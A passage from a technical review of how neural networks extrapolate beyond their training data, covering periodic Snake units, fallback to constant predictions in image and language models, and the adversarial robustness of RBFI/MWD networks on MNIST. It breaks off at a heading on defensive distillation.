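The parameter a sets the frequency. The slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function never decreases. Two opposite units cancel the straight part and leave a periodic function:

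Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = (2/a)·sin²(ax)

If the weights do not cancel exactly, the prediction drifts. A leftover slope of 0.01 adds an error of 1 at x = 100.

With a = 10, a Snake network trained on sin(x) continued the wave at the correct frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide Snake network with suitable weights can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function as closely as desired at every x, however large. They call this a universal extrapolation theorem. It shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them.

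*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that training Snake networks often drove the frequency as high as possible and missed the solution that Fourier theory provides. When the frequency was trainable, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function itself.

The tests on real data also leave room for doubt. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks on 25 measurements of one person's body temperature over ten days. For a time twenty days later, the ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39 °C. The Snake network's predictions stayed within the normal range and placed the daily minimum around 4 a.m., a time of day with no measurements. There was no test set, so the researchers judged the predictions by what is generally known about body temperature.

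In another test, the networks trained on US share prices up to January 2020. The Snake network had the lowest error over the next four months, but it predicted a long recession lasting until about early 2022. Prices instead reached new records before the end of 2020. A network of periodic units can continue a cycle that the real process does not follow.

### Changing the inputs or the architecture

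Transforming the input is another way to supply the missing structure. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on sin(x) from −π to π and tested it from π to 3π. A second network of the same design received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x.

| Input | Error inside the training range | Error from π to 3π |
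|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These percentages are the average absolute error divided by the average absolute value of the target. Predicting zero everywhere would score 100%, so the first network did worse than that beyond its training range. The second network never had to extrapolate, because the point (cos x, sin x) goes round the same circle again as x runs from π to 3π, and one of its inputs was also the target. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to know the right features in advance, and does not show that a network can discover periodicity.

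The training data give little guidance on which features are right. A Taylor polynomial of degree 9 stays within about 1% of sin(x) between −π and π. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. With noisy data, the two can be impossible to tell apart. Aguilar and colleagues proved that if two functions differ by ε on average (root mean square) over the training range, no test on n examples with noise of standard deviation σ can identify both correctly with a probability above

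Φ(√n·ε / 2σ)

With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 examples, this limit is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The limit applies to every selection method that uses only this range, including validation on held-out examples.

A pre-trained model can supply the structure without being given the features. TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other time series, continued the raw sine values with an error of 8.9%. But when Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial, it continued those as a sine wave too, with an error of 9.5% measured against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Its low error on the sine therefore came from a tendency to continue such curves as waves, which happened to be correct there.

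Designers can also build the non-linear step into the architecture, leaving only a linear function to learn. Xu and colleagues tested this on graph neural networks, which update a value at each node of a graph from the values at neighbouring nodes. A standard algorithm for finding shortest paths repeats the step

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u)

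If the network takes the minimum as a fixed operation, the trained part only has to add two numbers. If it sums over neighbours instead, the trained part also has to reproduce the minimum, which the theorem predicts will fail outside the training range. Networks with a built-in minimum did extrapolate better to larger graphs and longer edges.

The same researchers trained networks to predict the motion of stars under gravity. The networks performed better on unseen masses and distances when the researchers replaced empty edge features with each star's gravitational pull, computed from the positions and masses already in the input. The new features added no information, but they made the network's task nearly linear.

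### Representability and observability

Rocha and colleagues state two conditions for extrapolation to succeed. The first, representability, is that the architecture can compute the target function exactly. The second, observability, is that the training data determine which of the functions the architecture can compute is the right one.

The function |x| meets both conditions for a ReLU network. It equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and any training range with zero inside it includes the corner and both slopes. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on such a range continues |x| with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also piecewise affine, so a large enough ReLU network can represent it. But a network trained on three of the teeth cannot continue the other 47, because their corners are outside the training range. The function x² fails the first condition because it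 is not piecewise affine, so a ReLU network cannot learn to continue it from any amount of data in a bounded range.

Training data between −3 and 3 cannot rule out corners outside that range. For example, |x| + ReLU(x − 10) fits the data as well as |x| does. For the network to continue |x| correctly, training must also favour fits without large changes of slope outside the data. A preference for small coefficients is one such preference, and the NTK analysis makes it explicit.

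Nor is success guaranteed when both conditions hold. With offsets, a deeper network of squaring units can still represent x², because

((x² + 1)² − (x² − 1)²)/4 = x²

and exact values on an interval determine a polynomial completely. Yet the four-layer networks extrapolated badly. Snake networks also failed on functions that they can represent.

Neural networks can also fail to extrapolate when a change of variables makes the target linear. Taking logarithms turns y = x² into log y = 2·log x. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. With logarithms, linear regression had an error of 3.2%, but a neural network had an error of 83.3%, barely better than its 85.1% without them. A tanh network would level off here even though the relation is a straight line. A ReLU network could represent the line, but log x runs only from 0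 to 0.69 in training, and the theorem of Xu and colleagues requires data on both sides of the origin.

### Whether only exact representations extrapolate

Rocha and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that a model, however closely it fits the examples, generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Their main evidence is that the same kind of network succeeds on |x| and fails on x². They argue that too little data or poor optimisation would cause more uniform failure.

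Whether this claim is true depends on what counts as generalising. If the model has to be correct at every distance, the claim is close to true by definition, because a model with no error anywhere computes the target function. If it only has to be accurate enough over a limited distance, the claim is false. A straight line stays within 10% of x² for some distance past the training range, and the Snake network continued a sine wave at the right frequency but the wrong amplitude. TimesFM's 8.9% error on the sine would be good enough for some purposes, though it is unclear what the model computes internally. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that a saturating network can stay close to a target that levels off even if it hasn't learned the target's formula.

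They also say that representability predicts precisely where networks fail. It explains why a ReLU network cannot follow x² indefinitely, but the four-layer quadratic networks failed on a target they could represent, so some failures come from optimisation. Representability is better understood as a necessary but not sufficient condition for being right at any distance from the training range.

Rocha and colleagues restrict the claim that errors diverge to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, because networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images often move towards a constant prediction instead. They regard this as the same failure, since a constant isn't the underlying law either. But for someone relying on the prediction, a constant near the average of the training data may be far less harmful than a line that grows without limit, and judging a model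 only by whether it is exact misses this difference.

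## Image and text models that fall back to a constant prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, the predictions of networks that take images or text often move towards a constant rather than extrapolating linearly. That constant is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction with the lowest average training loss when the input is ignored.

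### The constant for each loss

For N training examples with labels yᵢ and a loss L, the optimal constant solution is the value f that minimises

(1/N)·Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

With cross-entropy, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. If 60% of the labels are cats, 30% dogs and 10% birds, those are the predicted probabilities. With squared error, the best constant prediction is the average label.

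A Gaussian likelihood loss trains a network to predict both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

For a network that predicts a Gaussian, the best constant is the mean and standard deviation of all the labels. For three people aged 20, 30 and 70, the squared-error constant is 40, and the Gaussian constant is a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of 21.6. A classifier that falls back to its constant usually becomes less confident, and a Gaussian network predicts a wider spread. A squared-error network outputs only the number 40, so its users can't tell from the output that it has fallen back to its constant.

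### Measuring shift and distance

Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets, using ResNet and VGG convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text. Some distribution shifts were synthetic, such as noise added to CIFAR-10 photographs or blur added to faces. Others were natural, such as sketches given to a network trained on ImageNet photographs, or skin lesions from patients in another country.

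The researchers scored each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. The score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label on test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They measured how far predictions were from the constant using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For networks trained on squared error, they used the average squared difference instead.

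Kang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both measures. A test set containing only one kind of training image would get a high shift score even if the network handled those images well. The distances are comparable only between test sets with a similar mix of labels.

In the text experiment, the researchers tried to enlarge the shift in a set of Amazon reviews by keeping only the misclassified ones. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself bring the average prediction closer to the constant.

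### The trend and its exceptions

Predictions moved closer to the constant as the shift score rose, for all three losses and for both images and text, but they did not necessarily reach it. For example, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was far more confident on blurred noise than it would have been if its predictions had fallen back completely to the constant.

The Gaussian networks' predicted variance increased with the shift. This supports the explanation that networks fall back to the optimal constant over the simpler one that they just produce smaller outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a classifier with balanced classes, because small logits and the optimal constant give the same probabilities.

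Adversarial examples were one exception. FGSM images made from MNIST digits had a higher shift score than ordinary digits, but the classifier's predictions on them were farther from the constant. The other was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Users therefore can't predict from a shift score whether a network will fall back, because the score doesn't measure whether the change resembles something the network has learned to detect.

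### How the features shrink

Layer i computes Wᵢφᵢ(x) + bᵢ, where φᵢ(x) is the vector of features, the numbers it receives from the previous layer. According to the proposed explanation, training causes the features and weights to lie mostly along roughly the same few directions. An unfamiliar input produces features that point partly in other directions, and multiplying those components by Wᵢ gives very small values.

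Suppose a weight matrix keeps the first of two coordinates and discards the second. A training feature (5, 0) stays at length 5, but a shifted feature (3, 4), also of length 5, shrinks to length 3. If three layers in a row each preserve 60% of the length, about 22% remains.

Kang and colleagues measured this in a four-layer MNIST network and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. They calculated the share of the features' squared length that lay along the directions a weight matrix amplifies most. That share fell as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. They also divided the average squared length of Wᵢφᵢ(x) for shifted inputs by its value for training inputs. In the later layers this ratio fell as the shift grew, and the drop became larger with each layer.

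When little signal from the input remains, the biases largely determine the output. To isolate their effect, the researchers set the features near the end of the network to zero and ran the remaining layers. The output closely matched the optimal constant prediction for both a cross-entropy network and a squared-error network.

Shrinking the features in the last layer can greatly reduce confidence. With three equally common classes and zero biases, the constant prediction gives each class a probability of one third. Logits of (4, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.96. Shrinking the features tenfold reduces the logits to (0.4, 0, 0) and the confidence to 0.43, but the predicted class stays the same. If the classes instead made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, and the biases equaled the logarithms of those shares, the probabilities would approach 60%, 30% and 10% as the features shrank to zero.

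The same pattern appeared in a larger ResNet given sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also reports that unfamiliar inputs produce features closer to the origin, even in networks trained only with cross-entropy. In the exceptions, the features grew. FGSM made them larger in every layer, possibly because the attack pushes an image towards the directions that the weights amplify.

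### What the theorem proves

Kang and colleagues also analysed deep ReLU networks without biases. They assumed two classes, inputs of length at most 1, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had found that this kind of training tends towards the smallest weights that classify every training point with a given margin. In deep, wide networks, these weight matrices are close to rank one, meaning each responds almost only to one direction.

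If the shifted features in any layer have a component of at most ε along that layer's direction, the theorem limits the average size of the output to roughly

C₀·(ε + c^(1/L)·√((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and c are constants. As L grows, the second term approaches 1, not 0. The stated bound therefore doesn't show that the output vanishes, even when ε is zero. An intermediate step in the proof contains the smaller quantity √(c^(2/L)·(L + 1)/L − 1), which does tend to zero. With c = 2, it is 0.51 for 10 layers and 0.16 for 100.

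The proof assumes that training reaches the global optimum of the margin problem, whereas the earlier results guarantee only that it reaches a stationary point. The proof also does not show that unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, and their measurements support this.

A separate result covers a network whose only bias is added to the output. With labels of +1 and −1, the learned bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training points with the smallest margin. This bias approximates the optimal constant if those points have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, but the proof does not show that they do.

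### Why some networks grow certain and others fall back

A single network can move towards a constant prediction on some unfamiliar inputs and extrapolate linearly on others. This behaviour is therefore compatible with ReLU classifiers growing certain far from their training data and regression networks continuing in a straight line. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces the shrunken logits (0.4, 0, 0) in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the image's pixels by 25 also multiplies the logits by 25, giving (10, 0, 0) and a confidence of 99.99%.

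Changing an image's content can turn the features away from the directions that the weights amplify, while scaling the image keeps the features' direction and amplifies any remaining signal. The theorem about growing certainty concerns scaling without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues changed the content and, in their theory, bounded the input's norm, so the two results are compatible. This part of the explanation is mathematically sound, but the claim that changing the content usually shrinks the features rests on experiments and has known exceptions.

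The number of input coordinates may also matter. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide networks in the NTK regime, where predictions depend on a kernel. For fully connected networks, the kernel depends on inputs x and x′ through their lengths and the quantity

x·x′/n + σ²

where n is the number of coordinates and σ² comes from the biases. Take two opposite inputs of length 1, with σ² = 1. Dividing this quantity by its value when an input is compared with itself gives 0 for one coordinate and 0.999 for 3,072. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that a nearly constant kernel could explain the nearly constant predictions.

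This remains a conjecture, and it fits ordinary images poorly. The kernel is nearly constant only when the input's length is far below √n. Rescaling a CIFAR-10 image's pixel values to an average size of about 1 gives the image a length of about √3,072, or 55, so x·x/n is as large as σ² in the example.

Ziomek and colleagues also point out that their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that all have positive cosine similarity, which is improbable for random vectors with many coordinates. But raw pixel values are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two photographs can't be negative, although subtracting the average image reduces it.

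Rocha and colleagues argue that the difference comes from high-dimensional inputs, softmax outputs and normalisation layers, but they don't test this. Softmax can't be the whole explanation, because it allows both certainty and the optimal constant by limiting probabilities only to between 0 and 1, and because the squared-error networks fell back to a constant prediction without it.

The evidence about layer normalisation is firmer. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps its expected output bounded across all inputs, even those far from the training data. Without one, some training sets make the outputs grow without bound. The guarantee depends on how gradient descent trains the network, since other weights can fit the same data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs.

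Networks were trained to predict a structural measure for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested on larger proteins. The share of variation explained there was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without, although the two had scored about the same on small proteins. The theorem rules out unlimited growth in the output, but the output can still level off far from the optimal constant. Normalisation also isn't necessary for falling back to a constant, because Kang and colleagues found shrinking features without it. A direct test would vary the length, content and dimension of the inputs separately in one architecture.

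### Using the constant as a reason to abstain

If a network tends to fall back to a known constant, a designer can choose the loss so that the constant leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this on selective classification, where a model may abstain from answering. The reward was +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining.

They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5. The constant for abstaining is 0, so a network that falls back completely will abstain. A partial fallback can also be enough, because if the predicted reward for the best class starts at 1 and falls in a straight line towards −3.5, it drops below 0 after 22% of the distance.

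The baseline was an ordinary classifier trained on the correct classes. Abstaining is never the correct label, so the constant prediction this classifier falls back to does not favor abstaining. As an upper benchmark, the researchers also calibrated a classifier on the shifted data itself and had it abstain whenever its confidence fell below the best threshold.

On four image datasets, all three methods earned similar rewards on familiar inputs. As the distribution shift grew, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. The network earned less than the upper benchmark, but this gap was small compared with its lead over the classifier.

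The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, however. With these rewards, answering at confidence p earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. A fairer baseline would have been a classifier calibrated on familiar data that answers only above that threshold. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not as good as the best existing ones, and present it to illustrate how the choice of loss affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

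### Large language models

A language model predicts the next token, so its optimal constant prediction is the frequency of each token in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that predictions move closer to these frequencies as a model becomes less confident, and identifies individual neurons that contribute to this shift.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a similar pattern in models with 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters. They wrote the probability of a token w as proportional to

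(frequency of w)^λ × (support for w from the context)

When the context supports two tokens equally and one is 100 times as common, λ = 1 makes it 100 times as probable and λ = 0.5 makes it 10 times as probable. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ was high at the start and fell as the text continued. It jumped back up when the researchers switched to a different passage partway through, and it stayed high when they shuffled the tokens.

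These results resemble a return to the optimal constant, but they are weaker evidence about extrapolation. Shuffled text and the first words of a passage give little information about the next token, so predicting from token frequencies works well there and is not only a fallback. In Llama 3.1 70B, λ became negative in long, coherent passages, which makes common tokens less probable than they would be based on context alone.

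The mechanism also differs from the one in the image networks. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) points out that a bias in the final layer could store the token frequencies, but reports that models don't learn to use it that way. Liu and colleagues found the frequencies along one direction of the matrix that converts the final features into logits. Without a bias, shrinking those features to zero would make every token equally probable, and the final normalisation layer largely prevents them from shrinking. The model therefore has to turn its features towards that direction to fall back to the token frequencies.

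Transformers that predict from tables of data may fall back to a constant prediction in another way. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) analysed models such as TabPFN, which receive a set of labelled examples along with each new case. If an unfamiliar case makes the model weight all the examples equally, the case's features become a plain average over the examples, and every such case gets the same prediction. The proof covers one simplified attention layer and assumes that the weights are equal. Lengthening the case's internal vector alone would instead concentrate the weight on a few examples. Nguyen and colleagues describe the constant prediction as the limit of a trend, not as what happens in any particular experiment.

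Fine-tuning can change which constant a language model falls back to. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They spread the labels evenly over A to D for questions on familiar subjects, but used only B and C for questions beyond the model's knowledge. On unfamiliar test questions, the predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. The model therefore learned its constant prediction from the unfamiliar examples rather than from the whole fine-tuning set.

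In another experiment, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Each question had four choices, and the reward was 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess averaged −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when the reward for abstaining was −3, and increasingly abstained when it was 0.

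## Networks built from highly non-linear units, and why gradient attacks stall on them

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that radial basis units were hard to push into confident mistakes but too hard to train in deep networks. De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, designed a variant that can be trained in several layers. On MNIST, his networks stayed above 93% accuracy under attacks that left a comparable ReLU network below 2%. Later attacks by his own group indicate that this is partly because few adversarial examples exist for such networks and partly because the earlier attacks failed to find those that do.

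### A unit that depends on its worst match

An ordinary Gaussian RBF unit adds up the squared differences between its inputs and a stored centre. De Alfaro's RBFI unit keeps only the largest:

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

Here w is the centre, and each uᵢ is a scaling factor that sets how much input i matters. The "I" stands for the infinity norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry.

The output is near 1 only if every input that matters is close to its stored value, and one large mismatch brings it near 0. De Alfaro compares this to an AND gate. He also uses an OR version, which outputs 1 minus the same quantity, and alternates the two types from layer to layer. Training keeps w between 0 and 1 and u between 0.01 and 3. With u = 0.01, moving a pixel across its whole range lowers the output by at most 0.01%. With u = 3, a pixel 0.3 away from its stored value lowers the output from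 1 to 0.44.

These networks also extrapolate differently from ReLU networks. Because every scaling factor is at least 0.01, moving an input far enough in any direction drives all the AND units in the first layer to zero. Beyond that point the network's output is the same in every direction, whereas a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100%. The constant output depends on the later layers' weights, so it may still be a confident prediction.

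### Checking the sensitivity bound

De Alfaro defines a unit's sensitivity as the fastest its output can change, per unit of ε, when each input may change by up to ε. For a ReLU unit this is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For an RBFI unit the paper gives (2/e)·max u², but differentiating the unit's output gives a different value.

Let t be the distance from the centre in the coordinate that decides the maximum, and u its scaling factor. The output is exp(−u²t²), and its slope has size

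2u²t·exp(−u²t²)

This is greatest at t = 1/(u√2), where it equals √(2/e)·u, or about 0.86u. The sensitivity is therefore √(2/e)·max u. With u = 3 this is 2.57, while the printed formula gives 6.62. For scaling factors below 1.17 the printed value is too low, so it isn't a valid bound.

Two other results in the same paper suggest that the error is only in the text. First, the paper gives a sensitivity of √(2/e)·‖u‖₂ for an ordinary RBF unit. The two kinds of unit are identical when there is a single input, so their sensitivities must agree in that case. Second, the paper reports a computed bound of 43.72 for a trained four-layer network. Multiplying the corrected bound across four layers with u = 3 gives 43.8, whereas the printed formula gives about 1,900.

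The main argument still holds after the correction, because an RBFI unit's sensitivity does not grow with the number of inputs, whereas a ReLU unit's does if its average weight stays the same.

Comparing the two kinds of unit by sensitivity alone is misleading, however, because an RBFI unit's output only ranges from 0 to 1. With u = 3, changing its inputs by 0.3 can move the output across 68% of that range. The bound for the whole network is also too loose to explain the reported robustness. Two outputs can differ by at most 1, so a bound of 43.72 guarantees, at best, that a prediction stays the same when each pixel changes by less than about 0.011.

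De Alfaro acknowledges that the bounds are of little use for comparing architectures. Penalising the bound during training reduced it to a few hundred for ReLU networks, but FGSM attacks still fooled them easily. The penalty did help RBFI networks. Raising the limit on u from 3 to 10 made them less robust to PGD attacks, but a small penalty recovered most of the lost robustness.

### Why digits suit these units

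Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a pixel usually either matches the stored value or differs from it by nearly the full range. For example, a unit might have u = 3 and a stored value of 0 for some pixel. If the pixel is 0, its term allows an output of up to 1, and an attack with ε = 0.3 can lower this limit to 0.44. If the pixel is 1, its term limits the output to 0.0001, and the attack can raise this limit only to 0.012. These values are still far enough apart for a later layer to distinguish the two cases.

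Changes to other pixels do not add to this effect as they would in a linear unit. At ε = 0.5, though, an attacker can turn both pixels the same grey, and the output is 0.11 in either case. The unit's behaviour gives reason to expect robustness on digits up to a fairly large budget, but weaker reason to expect it on photographs, where differences of 0.3 between pixels often carry information. The published tests cover only fully connected networks on MNIST.

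### Where the gradient goes

A unit that really does resist small changes can also keep gradient attacks from finding the changes that would succeed. The table shows a single coordinate with u = 3. The last column gives the slope under a substitute that de Alfaro uses for training, which is explained below.

| Distance from centre | Output | True slope | Substitute slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
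| 0.24 | 0.60 | 2.57 | 3.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 4.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.0007 | 0.011 | 5.63 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 5.69 |

The unit is flat both at its centre and far from it, and black and white pixels often fall in one of these two places. At the centre, the first-order estimate of the effect of a 0.3 change in input is zero, but the change actually lowers the output by 0.56. Backpropagation also multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so four slopes of 0.011 give a product of about 0.000000015.

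A small slope stops attacks whose step length depends on the size of the gradient. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it takes the same full step whether the gradient is 0.000000015 or 1, and a small slope stops it only if the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

The maximum causes a more direct problem for sign steps. Only the coordinate with the largest scaled difference affects a unit's output locally, so the slope for every other coordinate is exactly zero, and a sign step leaves those coordinates unchanged. In a network, each of the ten outputs depends locally on one unit in the layer below, which depends on one unit in the layer below that, and so on down to a single pixel. Unless several inputs tie for a maximum, the gradient of the loss is therefore non-zero for at most ten of the 784 pixels, and FGSM changes only those pixels, while on a ReLU network it can change all of them.

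A two-pixel example shows how such an attack can miss a large change in the output. Suppose both pixels have u = 3 and lie 0.50 and 0.49 from their stored values, so the output is 0.105. The gradient involves only the first pixel. Moving that pixel 0.3 closer raises the output only to 0.115, because the second pixel then determines it. Moving both pixels 0.3 closer raises it to 0.70. This change is within the budget, but the gradient at the starting point identifies only one of the two pixels that must move.

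Recomputing the gradient helps because the gradient shifts to the second pixel once the first has changed. An attack with many steps can work through the pixels in turn, but one with ten steps of 0.03 is unlikely to get through them when each step changes only ten pixels.

### Pseudogradients

The same flatness hinders training, as it did with the RBF units of 2014. De Alfaro trained RBFI networks of five sizes with true gradients, and their accuracy levelled off between 82.4% and 86.4%. He then replaced two derivatives in the backward calculation, leaving the units unchanged, and called the result a pseudogradient.

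Let zᵢ be the squared scaled difference for input i, and y the largest of these. The unit computes exp(−y).

- For the exponential, the true derivative is −exp(−y). The substitute is −1/√(1 + y), which falls much more slowly.
- For the maximum, the true derivative is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the rest. The substitute is exp(zᵢ − y), so an input whose zᵢ is 1 below the largest still receives 37% of the signal.

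At a distance of 0.9, the first substitution makes the slope about 500 times as large. With both substitutions, the same five networks reached between 95.0% and 96.8%. A network with six layers of RBFI units reached 95.5%, against 98.1% for a ReLU network of the same size, so depth was no longer an obstacle. Ordinary RBF units remained harder to train even with pseudogradients. This surprised de Alfaro, who had expected their smoother distance measure to help.

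A pseudogradient is not the slope of any loss, so following it can raise the true loss or stop somewhere that isn't a minimum. De Alfaro considers stopping at such a point very rare in practice. The results support this view to the extent that the networks train well, reaching 96.96% accuracy on clean digits, compared with 96.88% for sigmoid units and 98.62% for ReLU.

### The 2018 attacks

All three networks had layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units and were trained on ordinary digits. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Iterated FGSM started from the original image and took ten steps of 0.03, recomputing the gradient at each step. The noise test mixed 70% of the image with 30% uniform random noise.

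| Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% | 79.36% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% | 56.57% |
| RBFI | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% | 96.23% |

The PGD column looks suspect. PGD left the ReLU network at 67.40% accuracy, while iterated FGSM with the same budget left it at 0.06%. Adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly every digit, but PGD missed most of them, even with 20 random starts of 100 steps each.

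De Alfaro ran PGD with AdaDelta, an optimiser that sets step sizes from earlier gradients, whereas the usual version moves every pixel by the sign of its gradient. He suggests that following the gradient itself mainly changes the pixels with the largest slopes, while sign steps push every pixel to the limit. He also speculates that thousands or millions of restarts might close the gap, though increasing them from 20 to 100 made no appreciable difference.

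PGD performs badly even on the ReLU network, where adversarial examples are plentiful, so its results on the RBFI network are poor evidence that they are scarce there. On the ReLU network, PGD reduced accuracy by about 32% as much as iterated FGSM did. If it was equally effective on the RBFI network, its drop of 3.6 points would correspond to a true drop of about 11 points, for a robust accuracy near 85%. This is only a rough illustration, and PGD may well do worse on a network with flatter units. The table establishes only that the RBFI network's robust accuracy is at most 93.27%.

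De Alfaro recognised that FGSM and its iterated version might be failing because they lacked useful gradients, and he cites as support that even noise is a more effective attack than either. His table contradicts this at ε = 0.3, where noise lowered the RBFI network's accuracy by 0.7 points, FGSM by 2.1 and iterated FGSM by 3.7. If FGSM changed only about ten pixels per image, changing those ten lowered accuracy more than randomly changing all 784. The true gradient is therefore informative about only a few pixels.

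The paper also compares RBFI networks with ReLU networks trained on adversarial examples, and rates the RBFI networks best overall. The baseline is doubtful because the strongest of these training methods used the same kind of PGD, and adversarial training can only teach a network to resist the examples the attack finds. The ReLU networks trained with PGD did well against PGD but poorly against FGSM, as expected if their training examples were too weak.

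### Attacking with pseudogradients

An attacker who knows how the network was trained can also use pseudogradients. Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019), in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this attack on the same units, renamed MWD ("max of weighted distance"). The substitute derivative for the maximum is never zero, so a sign step can change many more pixels. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.3.

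| Attack | ReLU | MWD, true gradient | MWD, pseudogradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.98% | 94.90% | 85.88% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.06% | 93.27% | 78.92% |
| PGD | 81.20% | 92.30% | 90.70% |

Changing only the derivatives used by the attacker raised the error rate under iterated FGSM from 6.7% to 21.1%, so the earlier attack had missed about two thirds of these errors. The network still classified nearly 79% of the digits correctly, compared with almost none for the ReLU network, so the stalling of the gradient attack explains only part of the difference between the two networks.

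The 78.92% is again an upper bound, and a better attack would probably lower it. It comes from an attack that took ten sign steps from the original image, without random restarts. PGD with pseudogradients used 100 starts of 100 steps each but found fewer adversarial examples, leaving 90.70%. PGD was also less effective on the ReLU network than in the earlier paper, leaving 81.20% after 100 starts, compared with 67.40% after 20. The two tests used different numbers of images, but five times as many starts should not make an attack look 14 points weaker. An obvious next test would combine pseudogradients, sign steps, many more iterations and random starts.

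### A guarantee that needs no gradient

Agrawal and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on robust accuracy. They let each pixel take any value within ε of its original one, computed the resulting range for every unit in the first layer, then used those ranges to compute the next layer's, and so on. If the lowest possible output for the correct class is above the highest possible output for every other class, no attack within ε can change the prediction. The calculation involves no attack, so a stalled attack cannot inflate the bound.

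This method suits MWD units because their output range can never be wider than 1. If a pixel matches its stored value and u = 3, changing it by 0.2 lowers the output only to 0.70. In a linear unit, by contrast, the widths of the input ranges add up. With 784 weights of 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the output range is almost 16 wide, and the next layer adds up hundreds of such ranges.

By this calculation, MWD networks provably keep an accuracy above 83% at ε = 0.2, where attacks reduce the ReLU network's accuracy to below 5%. The lower bound is fairly close to the accuracy under the best attacks up to ε = 0.2, but the gap widens at larger ε, and the bound eventually falls to zero.

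The printed formulas for a unit's range are wrong, however. The unit computes exp(−max zᵢ), which is the smallest of the values exp(−zᵢ), so both ends of the range should be minima over the inputs. The paper gives maxima instead. Suppose a unit has two inputs with u = 3, one equal to its stored value and the other 0.5 away. The values of exp(−zᵢ) are 1 and 0.105, so the output is 0.105. With ε = 0, the printed formulas give 1 for both ends of the range, which excludes the actual output.

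This is probably another misprint. Among 784 pixels, some almost always match their stored values or have a scaling factor near zero. A program that followed the printed formulas would therefore assign nearly every unit in the first layer a range close to 1, whatever the image, and could hardly certify 83% of the digits. The guarantee still depends on the software that computed it. If the software takes minima, most of the robustness at ε = 0.2 is real. The evidence at 0.3 is weaker because it comes mainly from attacks chosen by the group that designed the units.

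### Defensive distillation

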